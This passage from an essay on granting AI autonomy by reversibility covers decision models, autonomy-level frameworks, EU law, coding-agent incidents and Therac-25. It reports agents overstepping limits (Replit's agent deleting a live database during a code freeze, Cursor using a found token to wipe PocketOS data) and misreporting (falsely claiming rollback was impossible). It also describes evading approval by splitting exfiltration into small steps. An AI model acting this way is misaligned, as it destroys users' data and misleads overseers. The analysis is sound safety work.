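- If adoption is irreversible, adopting now is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 3.
- If officials wait, they give up the 1 and adopt only a sound system, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.
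- If adoption is reversible, they collect the 1 and drop the system if it proves harmful, which is worth 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.

Without the new information, waiting would be worth 8 − 6 = 2, so the quasi-option value is again 6. Reversible adoption keeps all of that value without giving up a year's benefit.

The figure of 9 holds only if officials lose nothing by reversing adoption and the system does no harm in the first year. If they lose 5 by reversing, which they do one time in five, the expected value falls by 1 and reversible adoption is no better than waiting. The value of being able to reverse adoption therefore depends on how small that loss is and how soon people learn that they need to reverse.

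*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

Acemoglu and Lensman apply the same reasoning to many sectors at once. In their model, a sector should adopt a new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster, and that loss is proportional to the chance that the sector cannot switch back. A sector that could certainly switch back should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive than the old one. This is probably the closest thing to a formal argument for ordering sectors by reversibility, although it concerns reversing the handover rather than repairing a single mistake.

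In their model, it can take decades for every sector to adopt the technology. In one calculation, they assumed a 20% chance that the technology would prove harmful, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance that a sector could not reverse its adoption. Full adoption took about 40 years when the technology improved by 2.6% a year and almost 60 when it improved by 3.8%. Technology that improves faster spreads more slowly because they assume that its potential damage grows with its abilities. The inputs are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts.

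### When only use reveals the harm

Both the model and the value of 8 for waiting depend on information arriving even if no one adopts the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions that assumption. Laboratories can test a drug before it goes on sale, but they may not be able to show how AI changes the way students learn, or how a new social media algorithm changes behaviour once millions of people use it. If only adoption reveals the outcome, waiting provides no information about it, and the value of 8 no longer holds.

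| Choice | Outcome becomes known anyway | Only adoption reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt irreversibly now | 3 | 3 |
| Wait a year | 8 | 2 |
| Adopt reversibly now | 9 | 9 |

The value of waiting drops from 8 to 2, because officials know no more after a year than they did before. Waiting is now worse than irreversible adoption. The advantage of reversible adoption over waiting grows from 1 to 7, so reversibility matters even more when people can learn only from use.

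Officials who can't reverse adoption can still start small. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the scale of adoption, so if half of the possible users adopt a harmful system, officials discover the harm half the time. In the example, officials who adopt at half scale gain 0.5 in the first year, and the chance that the system is sound adds an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the system is harmful and they find out, they are stuck with it at half scale, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 15 = 1.5. If it is harmful and they don't find out, they expand it, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 30 = 3. Starting at half scale is worth 0.5 + 8 − 1.5 − 3 = 4, more than adopting everywhere (3) or waiting (2).

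A more revealing trial would be worth even more. If adoption at one-tenth scale were certain to expose any harm, it would be worth 0.1 + 8 − 0.6 = 7.5, even though nobody could reverse it. A small trial that shows little about wider use loses most of that advantage.

Gans's general results fit this pattern. When adoption is reversible and people can discover harm only through use, the chance to learn is a reason to adopt faster. When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious and can lead pessimists to adopt a little to learn about the harm. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) called for more small-scale experiments and for ways to make AI adoption more reversible.

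### Losses from delay

Sunstein objects that, in one sense, every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, nobody will have that oil when they otherwise would have. Precautions can also do lasting harm. Limits on fossil fuels may lead a country to build nuclear plants, which carry their own irreversible risks, and money spent on new equipment is gone even if the danger proves small. Sunstein concludes that officials often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". In an earlier article, he wrote that universal precaution would forbid every step, "including no step at all".

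Sunstein treats reversibility as a matter of degree and looks at how serious a loss is and what it would cost to restore the earlier state. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but too minor to need a special policy. Delay also differs from destruction because it leaves the resource in place. If the government puts off drilling for oil in Alaska for five years, it can still drill afterwards, whereas a logged redwood forest would take centuries to grow back.

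The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* adds that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. For instance, saving energy could replace some offshore drilling without creating a comparable danger. Officials should therefore look for a third option before they accept that both choices are irreversible.

The calculation can also include the benefit lost by waiting. In the example, officials who wait lose only the first year's benefit of 1. If that benefit were 6, irreversible adoption would be worth 6 + 8 − 6 = 8, the same as waiting for an outcome that becomes known anyway. If the benefit were greater than 6, officials should adopt at once, even though they could never reverse the decision.

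Sunstein's objection is hardest to answer where delay kills people. Some implants, for example, have to act immediately to help at all. A death caused by a hospital holding back a better AI system is as irreversible as one caused by the system's mistake, so reversibility can't determine which choice is better. Officials have to compare how many people each choice would probably kill and how sure they are of those estimates. They can end a delay once the evidence improves, but that doesn't help people who have already died.

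## How the criteria are combined into an order

Most fields do well on some criteria and badly on others. Felling a forest is slow, visible and easy to stop, but nobody can put the old trees back. A spam filter acts too fast for anyone to step in, yet the user can retrieve a message from the junk folder with one click. Ranking such fields requires a rule for combining the criteria.

### From five properties to a level of autonomy

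*Builder, Defender, Breaker* has one of the most detailed rules. It sets a maximum level of autonomy for each action AI systems take when they write, defend and attack software.

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Supplies information at most | Perform the action |
| L1, advisory | Proposes an action | Decide and act |
| L2, approved autonomy | Prepares the action and carries it out after approval | Approve each action (in the loop) |
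| L3, bounded autonomy | Acts alone inside an operating envelope | Set the envelope, watch, stop the system if necessary and check a sample afterwards (on the loop) |
| L4, full autonomy | Acts alone | Learn of it afterwards or not at all (out of the loop) |

The level depends on five properties of the action. *Consequence* is how severe the harm would be if the action were wrong. *Reversibility* is whether people can undo it, and how quickly. The paper calls this the most important property because it "converts an error into a cost". *Time-criticality* is high when the decision must be made before a competent person could review it. *Verifiability* is whether a check independent of the AI can confirm that the action was right. *Adversarial exposure* is high when an attacker can influence what the system sees, or when the action affects the AI's own training data, model or monitors.

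An action may run at L4 only if its consequence is low, the undo is automatic and fast, a strong independent check exists and attackers have little influence. Removing duplicate security alerts qualifies. An action may run at L3 if it misses one of these conditions, or if it leaves no time for review but is easy to undo or verify. L2 is for actions that are serious or hard to undo but leave time for an informed review, such as adding AI-written code to a login system. If no good check exists and the action is serious or exposed to attackers, the AI may only advise (L1). Some actions meet the conditions for both L2 and L1, and the cautious reading is to use L1.

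Only people may make decisions such as changing what the software is supposed to do, changing an operating envelope, accepting the remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, switching off a safeguard or signing off an incident. Many of these decisions change the limits on the AI or the checks on its work, so an AI that could make them could widen its own authority.

### Setting an envelope and isolating a server

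An operating envelope lets people make the decision in advance. For software that blocks suspicious internet addresses, an envelope might limit each block to an hour, allow no more than 100 blocks a day, and forbid blocking the company's own addresses. The software then acts at once within those limits, and staff review a sample of the blocks later. If there is more work than staff can handle, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends widening the envelope rather than approving actions less carefully, and recording the name of the person who decided to widen it.

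One of the paper's examples is isolating a production host, which means disconnecting a live server from the network. In the earlier hospital example, intruders can copy all the patient records before an analyst can tell whether the traffic is an attack, so there is no time for review. The consequence of a mistake is high because staff lose access to the server, which rules out L4. The software may isolate the server at L3 if the hospital has tested its automatic restoration.

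Unless the hospital has tested restoring the server, the maximum is L2. But an analyst who needs ten minutes cannot give an informed approval within two minutes, so the software may not isolate the server, and the intruders get the records. The hospital can change this result by building and testing a way to reconnect the server, without improving the AI.

The paper is inconsistent about whether a good check can make up for an action being hard to reverse. Its conditions for L3 allow an urgent action that is easy to verify, even if it is hard to reverse. Yet it defines L3 as covering only reversible actions, and it assigns L2 to a server without tested restoration. The stricter reading seems better for severe harm, because a check makes mistakes less likely but can't repair the ones it misses.

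Nobody has yet shown that the proposed rule reduces harm. It also leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "high" and "low", so two companies could give the same action different levels.

### Capability and permission

*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes tasks by eleven characteristics: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background information the task needs, and how sensitive it is) and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of taste). It does not rank or weight them, but it does explain how some of them affect delegation. Tasks that are hard to reverse, such as making a trade, deleting a database or emailing an outsider, call for stricter controls on liability and authority than drafting the email or flagging a database entry. Tasks with easily checked results, such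 as mathematical proofs, can go to an untrusted agent.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the authors' employer, the oil company ExxonMobil, decides what its agents may do. Reviewers first grade the system's capability from C1 to C5. This grade caps its permission, which ranges from A1 (a person calls on it for one small task at a time) to A5 (it runs operations under policies that people set beforehand). The reviewers then lower the permission if they judge the risk unacceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

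One of the company's systems helps oilfield engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It searches records, reads equipment drawings and calculates equipment sizes. Its capability level, C3, would allow it to act under supervision (A3), but the company keeps it at A2, where it only gives advice. Zheng and colleagues explain that nobody can check its answers against an independent record of the correct answers, and that physical actions in an oilfield are largely irreversible. Once a crew has installed equipment of the wrong size down a well, no one can undo that decision.

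A second system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is more capable than the first (C4) and has more permission (A3), because staff can verify its output and reverse its repairs. It doesn't have A4, which would let it work without step-by-step supervision, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the repaired data. The repairs are therefore less reversible than they seem when considered individually. Zheng and colleagues report no accident rates for either system, so their examples show how a company applied the criteria but not whether it chose well.

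A system can also gain more permission over time as evidence about it accumulates. In *HAIF*, an AI should spend at least three work cycles in the lowest tier, five in the next and eight in the third before it reaches the fourth. With two-week cycles, that takes at least 32 weeks. One critical error moves it down immediately, and any team member can demote it without formal approval. The cycle counts are estimates, and *HAIF* does not test them in the field.

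### Adding up scores or setting minimums

A ranking can combine scores in two ways. A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, so a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. A *threshold* sets a minimum for each criterion, and a sector that falls below any minimum is not allowed autonomous AI, however good its other scores are.

The two methods can produce opposite orders. The table shows invented scores for three fields, from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest. Benefit payments score low on observability because a family that is underpaid may never find out.

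| Field | Time to harm | Observability | Override speed | Reversibility | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forestry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.00 | 1 |
| Benefit payments | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.50 | 2 |
| Parcel routing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 | 3 |

With equal weights, forestry goes first and parcel routing last. With a minimum score of 3 on every criterion, only parcel routing qualifies for autonomy. If officials later lower the minimum to 2, benefit payments also qualify, and forestry qualifies only when the minimum is 1.

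Changing the weights does not remove the disagreement. If reversibility gets half the weight and the other three criteria share the rest equally, forestry drops to last at 3.0, behind parcel routing at 3.5 and benefit payments at about 3.7. Benefit payments still come before parcel routing, even though their errors are the hardest to see. A weighted sum always sets how much one criterion can make up for another, and here someone would have to defend the claim that fast harm matters enough to offset hidden harm.

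Merging criteria, like adding their scores, can give a small permanent harm the same grade as a large repairable one. This can happen in MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from a business research centre, which sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk and counts reversibility as part of risk. *HAIF* also has no separate score for reversibility and treats correctable errors as less consequential.

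In other respects *HAIF* uses thresholds. If a task is poorly defined or its result is hard to verify, the AI may only assist a person, however good its record. If an error on such a task would be serious, the AI may not take part. When an error would be serious on a well-defined, easily checked task, a person must still review every result, even if the AI has a mature record.

In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) propose an especially strict threshold on theoretical grounds. They would give AI no authority over any decision that would be very hard to reverse, such as using force, issuing a binding legal judgment or shutting down critical infrastructure. However, a plant may need an automatic shutdown because its operators are too slow, and under this rule it would have to use simpler machinery for that job.

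Requiring every use of AI to meet a threshold on all four criteria would be too strict in many cases. It would block the spam filter, which leaves no time to step in but does little harm that a user can't undo. The criteria can partly stand in for one another, because people may never need to reverse a harm they can prevent, and have less need to prevent one they can fully reverse. A second saved in detecting a problem also adds as much to the intervention window as a second saved in stopping it. A better rule would add up the times first, then require either a positive intervention window or cheap and complete recovery. For severe harm, it could require both.

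Such a rule still depends on where officials set the minimums. A field just below a minimum would wait while a nearly identical field just above it went ahead. The minimums also leave out the benefit of autonomy, so officials would have to consider separately whether waiting would lead to deaths.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act is the closest legal counterpart for whole fields. It imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that other EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate. Annex III covers other uses, grouped by area. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, names biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these areas. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, also mentions credit scoring and critical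 infrastructure.

Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to Annex III, but only in areas the annex already covers and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether those people can opt out, and how much good the system would do. The article sets no minimum for any criterion and leaves the weights to the Commission's judgement, so the method is closer to a weighted sum than to a set of thresholds.

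One criterion is how far the system's outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available. But an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The Commission can add a use only if it poses a risk of those harms, so this criterion will rarely count in a system's favour. For example, if an employer's AI rejects a job applicant on grounds of race, the rejection does not count as easily reversible under the law, even if the employer offers the applicant the job the next day.

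Another criterion is whether EU law already provides effective redress, not counting claims for damages. The article therefore does not treat possible compensation as a safeguard.

A system listed in Annex III can still act alone. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context. As appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. A person on the loop can do much of this. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police, border, migration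 and asylum authorities.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law also exempts systems already on the market by the relevant date unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The dates follow legal categories and the readiness of technical standards, so they are not a schedule for handing control to AI.

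Singapore's framework for AI agents takes account of both the field an agent works in and the actions it can take. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* reports that the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the voluntary framework on 22 January 2026. According to IMDA, an agent's risk depends on factors such as the range of actions it can take, how reversible they are and how autonomous it is. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* lists the field's tolerance for error as another factor. An agent that updates customer records could therefore face tighter limits in a hospital than in a shop, even if the software can restore the records equally well in both.

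### Whether a sector is the right unit

A single company can have tasks at every level of risk, so grading a whole sector at once can misjudge much of the work in it. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* describes One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than 50 agents at work in early 2026, and a single grade for telecommunications would be wrong for most of what they do. Some agents draw up customer lists for marketing campaigns, which is low in both ambiguity and risk. Some suggest campaign ideas, which is ambiguous but low in risk. Others upgrade customers' phone plans, which is unambiguous but risky, so the company set a firm rule that they must never get a price wrong. Managing the network's power use is both ambiguous and risky, so an agent makes recommendations and people decide.

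The same is true within one job, such as security testing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* allows L4 for bombarding software with random inputs in an isolated test environment, L3 for running attacks against an isolated copy of a system, and L2 for attacking the live system.

Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 routine decisions a day, 950 about appointments and supplies and 50 about drug doses. If officials grade the hospital by its typical decision, the AI is allowed to set doses, but if they grade it by its most dangerous decision, the AI is not allowed even to move an appointment. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by listing particular uses within each area.

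Still, the case for sector rules is good, because some risks are visible only across a sector. Shu and Wei point out that many low-risk actions can add up to a high risk. Suppose 100 firms each take 100 actions a year, and each action has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible loss. If the chances are independent, each firm has about a 1% chance of such a loss in a year, which it might accept, but the chance that at least one firm has such a loss is 63%. If all the firms use the same AI model, their mistakes will tend to coincide, which makes a year with at least one loss less likely but a year with many losses more likely. A firm also can't assess from its own tasks alone how tightly the firms in its sector are coupled.

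Recovery often depends on institutions that firms share. A bank can reverse a mistaken transfer more easily if other banks have agreed to return the money, and a patient can challenge a wrong decision only if someone runs an appeals process. Liability rules also usually cover a whole field. They determine who pays for a mistake, and therefore how much reason firms have to be careful. If each firm sets its own thresholds, the firms that bear the smallest share of the damage have the most reason to set them low, a problem that Acemoglu and Lensman model.

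A sector's regulator can set common thresholds, collect accident reports from every firm and order all of them to stop. EU law already relies on this kind of specialisation. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's duties where product-safety law protects people at least as well. It also gives the EU's AI Office sole charge of some systems whose provider also built the underlying model, except for AI in regulated products, certain systems from financial institutions and systems for the administration of justice.

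The most workable arrangement is probably for regulators to set thresholds and recovery requirements for a sector, and for firms to grade their tasks against them, subject to inspection. The sectors where the most work passes would then be the first to let AI act on its own.

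## Software: coding agents and deleted databases

Software is the first field in which AI agents have acted alone on a large scale. Programmers and companies adopted agents when they found them useful, without a regulator choosing software to go first. The field is therefore a rough test of whether people hand over reversible work first even when nobody plans it. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so many mistakes are easy to undo. But the same agents can often reach live databases, where a deletion may be permanent.

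### What agents do most

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) that the company's Claude models made for outside customers. Claude itself labelled the calls. Nearly half were in software engineering, and no other field had more than a few per cent. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

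The 73% figure is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. A person can also be involved without approving each action. Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of the sample, or about 8,000, but the risk adds up over a long job. An agent that made 200 typical calls would average 1.6 irreversible ones. Waghmare and Sufi found a much larger share of irreversible tools, but they counted the tools available, whereas Anthropic counted how often agents used them.

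Anthropic could see only its own customers, and it examined each call in isolation. It could not tell how calls combined into a longer job, whether a person reviewed the result later, or whether the job was a test. Counting calls also inflates software's share. If one agent fixes a bug with 100 calls and another books a table with two, each has done one job, but software accounts for 98% of the calls.

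Software also ranks first in data from outside Anthropic. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Software accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Stein did not see whether agents used the downloaded tools, and programmers are probably the people most likely to download tools from public code collections. In a later study of coding sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

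Software's lead fits the rule, but reversibility may not be the cause. Software engineers built the agents and were the first to use them widely. Anthropic also points out that people can run code to see whether it works, whereas checking an agent's work in law or medicine may take as much expertise as doing it.

A better test is whether people hold agents back when an action is hard to undo, and the evidence on this is mixed. Among the groups of similar calls in Anthropic's sample, automatic cryptocurrency trading had one of the highest autonomy scores, 7.7 out of 10. Claude rated its risk at only 2.2, although Stein warns that agents with tools to transfer cryptocurrency can cause immediate and irreversible losses. Some of the trades may have been simulations. Stein also found that tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November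 2024 and February 2026. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, and it is hard to say in advance which actions taken with them can be undone.

### From approving to watching

Programmers supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

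The two trends are compatible. A new user who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when it goes wrong, moving from in the loop to on the loop. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users at the start. Most interruptions were for reasons other than danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

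Newer figures suggest that many approvals involved little checking anyway. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment, testers caught about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, so they seem to think more about what an agent should do than about each step it takes.

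Anthropic has since made an automated check the default on most of its plans. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems and allows the rest, so reversibility is now an explicit part of deciding when a coding agent may act alone. The check caught 89% of the planted commands, but Willison, an independent developer, stressed that it missed the other 11% and named accidental database deletion as one of the remaining dangers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

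### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with the AI agent on Replit, a browser-based programming service. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had declared a "code freeze", telling the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted the app's live database of business contacts anyway. No technical barrier enforced the freeze. The agent could reach the database because Lemkin had built everything on Replit, which did not yet automatically separate the development database from the live one.

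Database commands take effect when they run, so Lemkin could only discover the deletion afterwards. The agent then wrongly told him that it had destroyed every version and that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Fortune (2025) says instead that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but the accounts agree that he got it back.

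Lemkin suspected that the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options. A user who believes such an answer may give up on data that still exists, or keep working and make recovery harder. Asking the company that runs the backups is safer. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

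### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to run their businesses. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found an access token, a stored key, on a developer's machine and used it to send a single deletion command to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The command erased the database and its attached backups in nine seconds.

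PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web addresses. Its founder, Jer Crane, said the company did not know the token could also delete live data. The backups were also lost because Railway kept them in the same storage volume as the database. PocketOS's latest usable copy was three months old. Crane said he had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage.

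Railway eventually recovered all the data. Particle News, a news aggregator, attributes this to disaster backups that Railway kept at another site. PocketOS could not have restored the data itself, so the deletion was hard to recover from under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, even though no data was permanently lost. The car rental companies still spent a weekend without bookings and customer records, and restoring those records later could not help any customers they had already turned away.

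Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours so users could restore them. Deletion through its programming interface, which software uses to send commands directly, was immediate. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that automated scripts had long relied on commands running at once, and that the agent was treated like a script. A week after the accident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour delay now applied to deletions through the programming interface too.

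Suppose a person needs ten minutes to notice a deletion and cancel it. If the data is permanently lost nine seconds after the command, the intervention window is minus 9 minutes and 51 seconds. With the 48-hour delay, the same agent and the same person have a window of plus 47 hours and 50 minutes. The database is still unavailable until someone restores it, so the delay can prevent data loss but not the outage. Even 48 hours may be too short. If an agent deletes a database on Friday evening at a firm that is closed until Monday, the data will be gone before anyone returns.

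Both customers got their data back, but they may not be typical. Each complained to a large audience and got a response from the provider. A less prominent customer might have had less help.

### A test on 177 incidents

In *Agentic Accountability*, Bahidika (2026) tried to estimate how past accidents would have changed under a rule that sets the amount of oversight by an action's stakes and reversibility. Bahidika applied the rule to 177 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near misses that covers many kinds of AI besides coding agents.

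| Tier | Oversight | Example in software | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Act and keep a log | Read stored code | 121 (68%) |
| T2 | Act and notify a person, who can revoke it | Propose a change to the code | 9 (5%) |
| T3 | Ask first | Merge the change into the main version | 6 (3%) |
| T4 | Never act alone | Some releases to a live system | 41 (23%) |

All 41 incidents in T4 caused tangible harm. In 26 of them, the system had medium or high autonomy, and Bahidika argues that these are the cases where the rule would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm.

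The pilot supports little of that argument because it never scored reversibility. Bahidika assigned the tiers from the system's autonomy and the harm that occurred. Every incident with tangible harm went into T4 automatically, so it is unsurprising that T4's rules would have forbidden them. A near miss went into a lower tier than an accident, even if the same action could have caused either. A company couldn't assign tiers this way, because it has to choose the tier before it knows the outcome.

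The other 15 harmful incidents had low autonomy, which Bahidika defines as a person approving each consequential action. The scoring table puts them in T4, but the analysis of what the rule would have changed puts them in T2, where the system acts first and notifies someone afterwards, which is less oversight than these systems already had. If the labels are right, more than a third of the harmful incidents happened with a person in the loop.

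Pairs of raters agreed moderately to substantially on the tiers, scoring 0.58 to 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, although one pair had rated only eight of the same incidents. A catalogue of accidents also leaves out the times an agent acted alone and nothing went wrong, so it cannot show how much useful work the rule would block. Bahidika does not present the pilot as conclusive and acknowledges that it assumes perfect enforcement.

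The paper's most useful idea for software may be *tier laundering*, in which a series of low-tier actions adds up to a high-tier one. An agent might read a file of passwords and then send it out in 25 small pieces, none of which would trigger a request for approval. Bahidika proposes tracking sequences of actions and raising the tier as they accumulate, but has not tested a system that does so.

### Scoring code and live data

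Software needs at least two sets of scores. The scores below are judgements on the same scale as before, where 5 is safest. They apply to code that is not yet in use and to deletions of live data that take effect immediately.

| Criterion | Code under version control | Live data |
|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 5: a bad change harms few people before release | 1: nine seconds at PocketOS |
| Observability | 3: tests expose many mistakes, but can miss a subtle security hole | 2: a missing database is obvious, but altered or copied records may not be |
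| Override speed | 5: a reviewer can refuse the change | 1: the command finishes before anyone can stop it |
| Reversibility | 4: the earlier version remains, though a careless undo can erase a colleague's later work | 2: recovery depends on backups that the agent cannot reach |

If the minimum score is 3 on every criterion, code passes but live data does not. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly separates isolated copies from live systems in security testing.

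Observability is the weakest score for code and would be hard to raise. In July 2026, OpenAI did not notice its agent's intrusions into another company's systems for about a week, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). OpenAI later gave the same timeline in an account summarised in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

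For deletions of live data, a deletion delay and separate backups would raise the scores for time to harm and reversibility to about 4. They would not raise the scores for disclosure, because nobody can recall a customer list once outsiders have copied it. A company could therefore let an agent delete records under those protections but still require approval before the agent sends any data out.

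Permission to write code should also be separate from permission to release it. Suppose an agent's change to a shop's payment program charges every customer twice. A reviewer can easily reject the change before release. If it runs for an hour, restoring the old version takes a minute and stops the double charges, but the shop still has to find and refund everyone who paid twice.

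## Medicine: radiation machines, implants and prescription renewals

By the mid-1980s, manufacturers had automated the delivery of radiation doses and electric shocks to the heart, even though a doctor can't undo either one the way a programmer can discard a bad change to code. A rule based on reversibility would have left both to people for a long time. Insulin pumps began to adjust their own doses only in the 2010s, although their mistakes are easier to catch, and in 2026 doctors in Utah were still checking an AI system's renewals of routine prescriptions. Of these four systems, only the one in Utah relies on the kind of AI behind today's agents, while the others run conventional control software.

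### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada had 11 of them. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the record of how AECL developed and checked the software is incomplete.

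The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam, about 100 times as strong as the one used for electron treatment, at a metal target in front of the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, nothing weakened it before it reached the patient.

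AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, which are physical devices that keep the beam off unless the machine is set up correctly. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to make the same checks. The Therac-20 also had one of the same software faults. Students at a Chicago clinic had been triggering the fault with unusual inputs, but the machine blew its fuses and nobody was hurt.

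Leveson and Turner describe two faults. One caused two accidents in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986. It was a *race condition*, in which the result depends on the timing of different parts of a program. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, went back, changed it to "e" for electrons and started the treatment. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the program could miss a correction made during that time. The screen then showed electrons and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

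The other fault caused an accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program kept a counter in a single byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. Each pass through a setup routine added one, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator who pressed the "set" button at that moment could fire the beam with the turntable in the wrong position.

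The operators were in the loop, since they started every treatment, but the machine gave them false information. The first Tyler patient was due to receive 180 rads but received 16,500 to 25,000, by later estimates, in less than a second. The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also displayed a dose that was too low, because the strong beam had overloaded the detectors. The operator was used to harmless pauses, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam struck the patient again. The video monitor was unplugged that day, and the audio monitor was broken.

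The first overdose ended before anyone could have responded, so a correct display could have prevented only the second. Preventing the first would have required a device that kept the beam off.

Hospitals went on using the machine for about 20 months after the first injury, which happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. AECL told the Marietta hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury. After the second accident, in Ontario, the company suspected a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the problem, but it changed the switch system anyway and said the machine was now far safer. After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers could not reproduce Malfunction 54, so the hospital put the machine back into service, and four days later the machine gave another patient a fatal overdose.

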